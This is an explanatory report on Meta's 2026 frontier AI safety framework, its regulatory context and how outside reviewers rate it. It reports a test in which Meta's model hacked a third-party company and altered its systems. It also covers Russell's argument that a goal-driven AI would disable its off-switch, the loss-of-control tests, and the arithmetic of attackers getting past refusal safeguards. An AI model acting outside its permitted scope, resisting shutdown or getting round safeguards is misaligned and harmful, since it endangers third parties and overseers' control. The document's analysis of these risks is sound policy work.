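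Russell and LeCun debated an earlier version of this idea online in 2019. Russell argued that a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that engineers would correct mistakes as they appeared. Russell doubted that people could foresee everything they needed to rule out. LeCun's explanation of the 2026 hacking incidents, that the agents did exactly what they were asked, sounds a lot like Russell's worry.

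Another difficulty with the jet engine comparison is that an airline can't carry passengers on a new type of engine until a regulator has certified it, even though engineers did make jet engines safe. Also, anyone running their own copy of an open model can remove its guardrails.

### Why Meta refused to sign the EU code

Meta's own objections are more about law and competition. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, the code asks developers to assess severe risks, use independent evaluators in most cases, and send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model goes on sale. It does not require the office to approve the model.

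Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July that the company would not sign the code. He wrote that it created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also thought it would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Kaplan had a point that a supposedly voluntary code can add to what the law requires, though he did not say in the announcement which measures he meant. Meta still had to comply with the Act and show by other means that it did.

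### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In the August 2026 essay that Meta published, Mark Zuckerberg gave a broader reason for resisting restrictions, calling the balance of power "the foundation of safety". If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but justice would improve if everyone had one. Similarly, a superintelligent hacker would let its sole owner break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their systems. Police and armies, he argued, would stay ahead of criminals because they could afford more computing power.

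Zuckerberg thought the greatest danger was that laboratories would train powerful models and keep them to themselves. This is a serious objection to a gatekeeper who controls only releases, because the developer of a blocked model could still use it while nobody else could. He also warned that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign rivals take the lead, though he accepted that a longer delay might be worthwhile if America's lead were large enough.

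The argument works best where defenders can use the same tool as attackers. Zuckerberg said that Hugging Face had used open models to fix weaknesses after a security incident, apparently the one that OpenAI's agents caused. The argument works less well for biology, where a vaccine may take months to develop and distribute. Zuckerberg acknowledged that there was little history to go on, and proposed controlling physical materials and changing strategy if "harmful examples emerge". A change in strategy at that point would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

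His argument also doesn't show that Meta should decide. An outside body could block the rare model that helps people make weapons and let the rest through, which would leave power widely spread. By promising to involve Meta's board, Zuckerberg accepts that one person should not decide alone.

### Meta's response to calls for outside control

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the idea, but Zuckerberg did not. He said it was up to each company to make its technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* that he considered market incentives and legal liability the best safeguards. He argued that people won't use agents that disobey them, so companies have a "strong natural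 incentive" to prevent disobedience.

Customers want obedient agents, but terrorists also want them, and the people terrorists harm are not Meta's customers. Liability could give Meta a reason to protect those people, though fear of liability was one of the main objections to SB 1047 two years earlier.

Zuckerberg then helped write an alternative. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico's sources described him as the chief architect of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The accord asks companies for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee. The auditor judges whether the controls work but has no power over releases. The accord has no penalties or timetable, and President Trump called it morally binding. By signing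 it, Meta accepted outside auditing in principle, but not an outside veto.

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's. The legislation would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve itself. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

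VandeHei and Allen gathered statements from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft in the days around the proposal, but none from Meta. Zuckerberg's August essay opposed almost any delay in releases, which suggests how Meta would respond. He might object less to the waiting period than to the power to block, since a company could still release a model to the public while it waited. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can bear its fixed costs but businesses with small custom models can't. LeCun has made a similar argument since 2023.

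### What the law now requires

Meta already has legal duties in the EU and California, and New York's are due to begin in January 2027. None of the three laws requires anyone's approval before a release.

| Law | Main duties for the most advanced models | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft and hacking | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
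| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk summaries by the time of release, report critical incidents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

Constantin notes that the AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not if they carry systemic risk. The law presumes such risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the figure in Meta's own rules. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model. This gives an outside body real power over Meta, but only after release, when it is too late to withdraw or recall an open model.

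California's law, which Meta described as a positive step, may matter more for the framework. A large developer must follow the rules it has published, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the developer materially changes those rules, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. So Meta still sets its own thresholds, but it now risks a penalty in California if it ignores them. If Meta used more than 10^26 operations to train Muse Spark Open, it would also have to publish risk summaries by the time of release. A model card can meet that requirement, so the promised full report could lawfully come later.

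Congress could change this arrangement. Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September 2026 that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By early December, the bill had not become law.

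## What do SaferAI and other reviewers find wanting, and has Meta answered them?

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored Meta's 2025 framework at 21%, which was still the fourth-best result among twelve companies. Meta's April 2026 rewrite addressed several of the reviewers' complaints, at least partly. It added a risk domain beyond misuse and some numerical tests, but it did not add an independent check on the result.

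### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, before Meta had a framework, and found risk management at the leading laboratories "very weak" (Chow, 2024, *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*). It based those ratings on everything the companies had published, including research papers, but has since scored only their safety frameworks, because it regards these as formal commitments. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes the next round, in July 2025, when Meta scored 22%. That was lower than Anthropic and OpenAI and slightly higher than Google DeepMind.

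*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's method in full. The method scores frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for only acknowledging it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. SaferAI weights the criteria by importance, averages the scores within each of four dimensions, and counts the dimensions equally. A company that says it "may consider" a step scores lower than one that commits to it.

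| Dimension | Meta | Median of 12 companies | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 21% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Meta did best on risk modelling, which covers how a disaster might happen. Its published threat scenarios earned it 41%, the highest score of any company. It did worst on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. G42, an Emirati company, placed third overall with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

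Small differences between companies' scores probably mean little. In mid-2025 SaferAI gave Meta 33% for risk identification, according to a scoring sheet published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), another nonprofit. By the end of the year the score was 23%, although Meta's change log lists no revision in between. SaferAI may have judged the same text more harshly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could score some passages differently.

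The benchmark is also demanding, since a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score only 54%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. All these figures are for Meta's 2025 text. SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026, so the figures here don't reflect its assessment of Meta's current rules.

SaferAI also scores commitments on paper rather than what Meta does. A company could earn points for a threshold set too high to catch anything, or for a promise it later breaks, while a company with careful staff and a vague document would score badly. SaferAI put Meta's framework within one point of Google DeepMind's, but Meta's wider safety work compared poorly. AI Lab Watch, a separate project that also counts research and model cards, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

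### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than documents. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including test results, incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its president wants governments to pause advanced AI development. But it left the grading to the panel, which included Stuart Russell, LeCun's opponent in the 2019 debate.

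The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Meta a D+, or 1.32 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Meta came fourth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of which scored above a C+. It had received an F in the first edition, in December 2024 (Tom's Guide, *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*), and a D in December 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025). Its score has risen in every edition, though the latest gain was only 0.22 points. Meta climbed from sixth to fourth partly because xAI dropped from fourth to seventh.

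The panel gave Meta's safety framework a C−, the company's best grade in any area. Reviewers praised the framework's "strong threat modeling" but considered it inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They also objected that it narrowed the range of risks it covers, did not disclose thresholds and gave the board no power over deployment. Meta and five other companies received an F for existential safety, though reviewers were pleased that Meta had started to engage with the subject.

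Meta's conduct lowered other grades. Reviewers gave the company a D− for current harms, citing its record on children's safety and a $375 million jury finding. They thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. This matters for the framework because an employee may be the only person not involved in a decision who knows that Meta has broken its own rules.

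The Future of Life Institute still relies mostly on public information and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades reflect the April rewrite but not the later open releases or the August hacking incident.

### Misuse and partial help

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, reviewed the framework the week Meta published it. The group praised Meta for keeping its Seoul promise and for considering attacks by governments as well as criminals. But it thought it strange that Meta covered only misuse by people when experts were predicting a year of AI agents.

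Meta answered this directly by adding the loss-of-control domain. Under the April rules, it first checks for basic warning signs, such as whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or carry out a hidden side task without doing its main task noticeably worse. A model that shows any of these signs goes on to harder tests, including research work typical of a senior engineer at Meta. Leading agents now handle tasks much longer than two hours, so most new frontier models should reach the harder tests.

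Meta also tests how a model tends to behave. Its example criteria are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on the Agent Misalignment test. Meta does not explain what the percentages measure. If the second is the share of trials in which a model misbehaves, a model could misbehave half the time and still pass. Meta calls both figures illustrative and weighs them with other evidence.

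The Center for AI Policy also criticised Meta for requiring that a model "uniquely enable" a scenario and that it have all the enabling capabilities. A model that solved one hard step for an attacker could have escaped the threshold. Meta has since largely replaced the "uniquely enable" requirement, and in its cyber tests it now considers it a concern if a model automates any single step that currently holds attackers back.

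### How high is the bar for cyberattacks?

Some early readers of the 2025 framework thought its cyber thresholds were very high and its safeguards thin. Meta listed measures such as fine-tuning, misuse filters and blocking by location, but gave little detail about how well they had to work and set no numerical pass mark.

In 2026 Meta added a numerical threshold for the first stage of cyber testing. The model attempts simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which it must break into one lightly defended machine or solve a self-contained puzzle. Meta measures its pass@10, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and does not have to run the harder tests.

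This screen is strict enough that a model can trigger further testing even if it fails most attempts. Suppose a model has the same chance of solving each challenge on each attempt. It then needs to succeed only about 13% of the time to reach 75% in ten attempts, because the chance of ten failures is 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%.

Once a model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and will not deploy it until the harder tests are done. For those tests, Meta gives example thresholds rather than a complete set. A model would be high-risk if it took over a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alert, even once in ten attempts. It would also be high-risk if it produced a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used software. For fraud, Meta says only that it will set thresholds for each capability it tests.

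Models can evidently reach the threshold for a high rating, since Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 high for cybersecurity before safeguards. The reviewer who called Meta's thresholds undisclosed was therefore only partly right. Outsiders can see the first threshold clearly, but much of the decision still depends on tests that Meta designs and scores.

The safeguards are also more detailed. If a model's cyber abilities reach the threshold, Meta promises to study whether they help attackers or defenders more, consider giving defenders special access, and retest the model with filters, rate limits and identity checks in place.

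### What a 40% refusal rate means

Meta's clearest numbers for chemical and biological safeguards come from BioTIER, a test that includes information useful for developing biological weapons. Meta's example criterion for a model above the moderate level is that it refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. The threshold drops to 40% under a typical set of adversarial attacks, such as prompts designed to trick the model.

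If a model has a 40% chance of blocking each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it would block three in a row about 6% of the time (0.4³). An attacker who tried three times would get at least one unsafe answer about 94% of the time.

An attacker would need more than one unsafe answer to build a weapon, and much depends on how often they can try again. If they needed ten separate pieces of information and could ask for each only once, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or less than 1%. With three tries at each, it would be about 52%.

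In practice the attempts may not be independent. A model might always refuse the most dangerous 40% of questions and always answer the rest, so asking again would gain the attacker nothing. Or the attacker might learn from each refusal and choose a better trick, making later attempts more likely to work. On a hosted service, the provider could also close the account after a few suspicious requests.

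Meta's requirement of 40% safe responses "against all adversarial attacks" in the set could mean 40% against each attack, or that the same 40% of the questions must stay safe whichever attack the tester uses. The second reading is considerably stricter, and the calculation above would not apply to it.

The 40% criterion is a minimum, which Meta says it may raise for riskier models or deployments. Muse Spark did much better than the minimum on Meta's own servers. Still, the minimum shows how much failure Meta is prepared to accept, and 40% is low for a safeguard meant to reduce a model's risk from high to moderate.

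### Refusals and open weights

A refusal rate is weaker evidence about an open model because users can try as often as they like without Meta noticing and can train the refusals away.

Meta responds by retraining a model itself in cyber skills, biology and chemistry before testing it for open release. Whether users can remove the model's refusals matters little if the retrained version still can't contribute substantially to a threat scenario. If it can, Meta has to show that the safeguards survive further training.

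Meta doesn't set a pass mark for that second case or specify how much data, money or computing power its imagined adversary has. Those resources matter because a safeguard might survive an afternoon of retraining but fail after a month. The 80% and 40% criteria don't provide the missing pass mark, because Meta presents them as results against prompts, not retraining.

### Who checks the result?

The most common complaint is that Meta evaluates itself. The Center for AI Policy called for binding independent evaluations in February 2025, and the Future of Life Institute still recommended auditing mechanisms for Meta's framework in July 2026. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness across the industry, with seven of the twelve companies scoring zero even for internal audit.

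Meta partly addressed the criticisms in April 2026 by naming the executives responsible and promising preparedness reports, but the new text doesn't require an outside audit.

Zuckerberg has since moved closer to his critics. *CIOs Face Unpredictable AI Access as Zuckerberg Breaks From Amodei-Altman Alignment* (Cross, 2026) reports that he promised the board a role in August, and that in September he called for independent evaluators but rejected a slowdown. The accord Meta signed that month includes an external auditor, who could tell the public whether Meta had followed its rules. Ratings of published documents can't show that.

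### Leaving the critical level

Meta's 2025 procedure for moving a model down from the critical level let the company change the test the model had failed. If Meta wanted to keep developing the model, it could add threat scenarios to the framework. Meta dropped the procedure in 2026.

Meta could also still avoid the critical label in some cases by proposing a narrower deployment. Under one half of the 2026 definition, a model that could uniquely enable a scenario is critical only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". The label therefore depends on Meta's plans as well as on the model. This may be sensible, because a model available to ten vetted researchers is less dangerous than one on the open internet. Under the other half of the definition, a model that is dangerous during development is critical whatever Meta plans to do with it afterwards.

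The Future of Life Institute's reviewers nevertheless concluded that Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had retreated on its commitment to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

Meta's security commitments also have a gap. At the critical level, it promises to protect the weights from theft or tampering only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The first condition is unavoidable, but the second lets Meta weigh the cost of protection against its business. Oddly, the high level has no such qualification, though a theft there would do less harm. Meta doesn't say what happens if adequate security costs too much, though it separately makes further development conditional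 on reducing the risk.

### The hacking incident

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta said in a statement that the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), and compared the case to earlier ones at other developers. A Chinese news report, 界面's *Meta旗下AI模型据悉在网络安全测试期间黑入一家公司* (2026), cites people with knowledge of the incident who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the other company's internal systems.

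The security firm Irregular was running the test, according to TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks*. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed the model's internet access on a mistake by this partner. Meta said it was investigating and would publish a full account once it had all the facts.

Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, drew a much broader lesson from the incident and used it to argue for a pause (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable" if companies could not contain today's models.

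The incident exposes a gap in Meta's framework. In April Meta listed AI that gets past an organisation's boundaries as an emerging concern, too poorly understood for a formal threshold, and four months later one of its models did something close to that. A single incident in a faulty test environment doesn't prove that future systems will be uncontrollable. The model was presumably trying to do the hacking task it had been given, and there is no sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own.

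It also complicates the case for outside testing. Independent evaluators need access to models in their most dangerous form, often with the safeguards off, so the risk also depends on how secure the evaluators are. Evaluators are still needed, but they should have to meet standards.

### The case for Meta's approach

Few outsiders defend the framework itself, and Meta's supporters tend to defend open models instead. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI. Lane believes people need shared access to AI to protect themselves, because attackers can use it against voting systems and public benefits. But he did not admire Meta, and he warned that only Meta would gain if everyone used its models.

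Meta argues in the framework that it should weigh benefits as well as risks, and choose safeguards that don't destroy the benefits. For example, a model that refuses every question about pathogens is useless to someone developing a vaccine. Meta proposes giving trusted researchers access with fewer restrictions, but this works only for hosted models.

Others share LeCun's doubt that open models add much risk beyond what people can already do. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Someone who still doubts the added risk might find Meta's 2026 rules too strict, because a model can be "a material factor" in an attack even if an equally good one is already available.

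Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the agency's finding is weak evidence about Muse Spark Open. The best way to settle the disagreement would be to measure how much a particular model improves people's performance on dangerous tasks. But the Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it graded, including Meta, had run such a trial on the flagship model it assessed.
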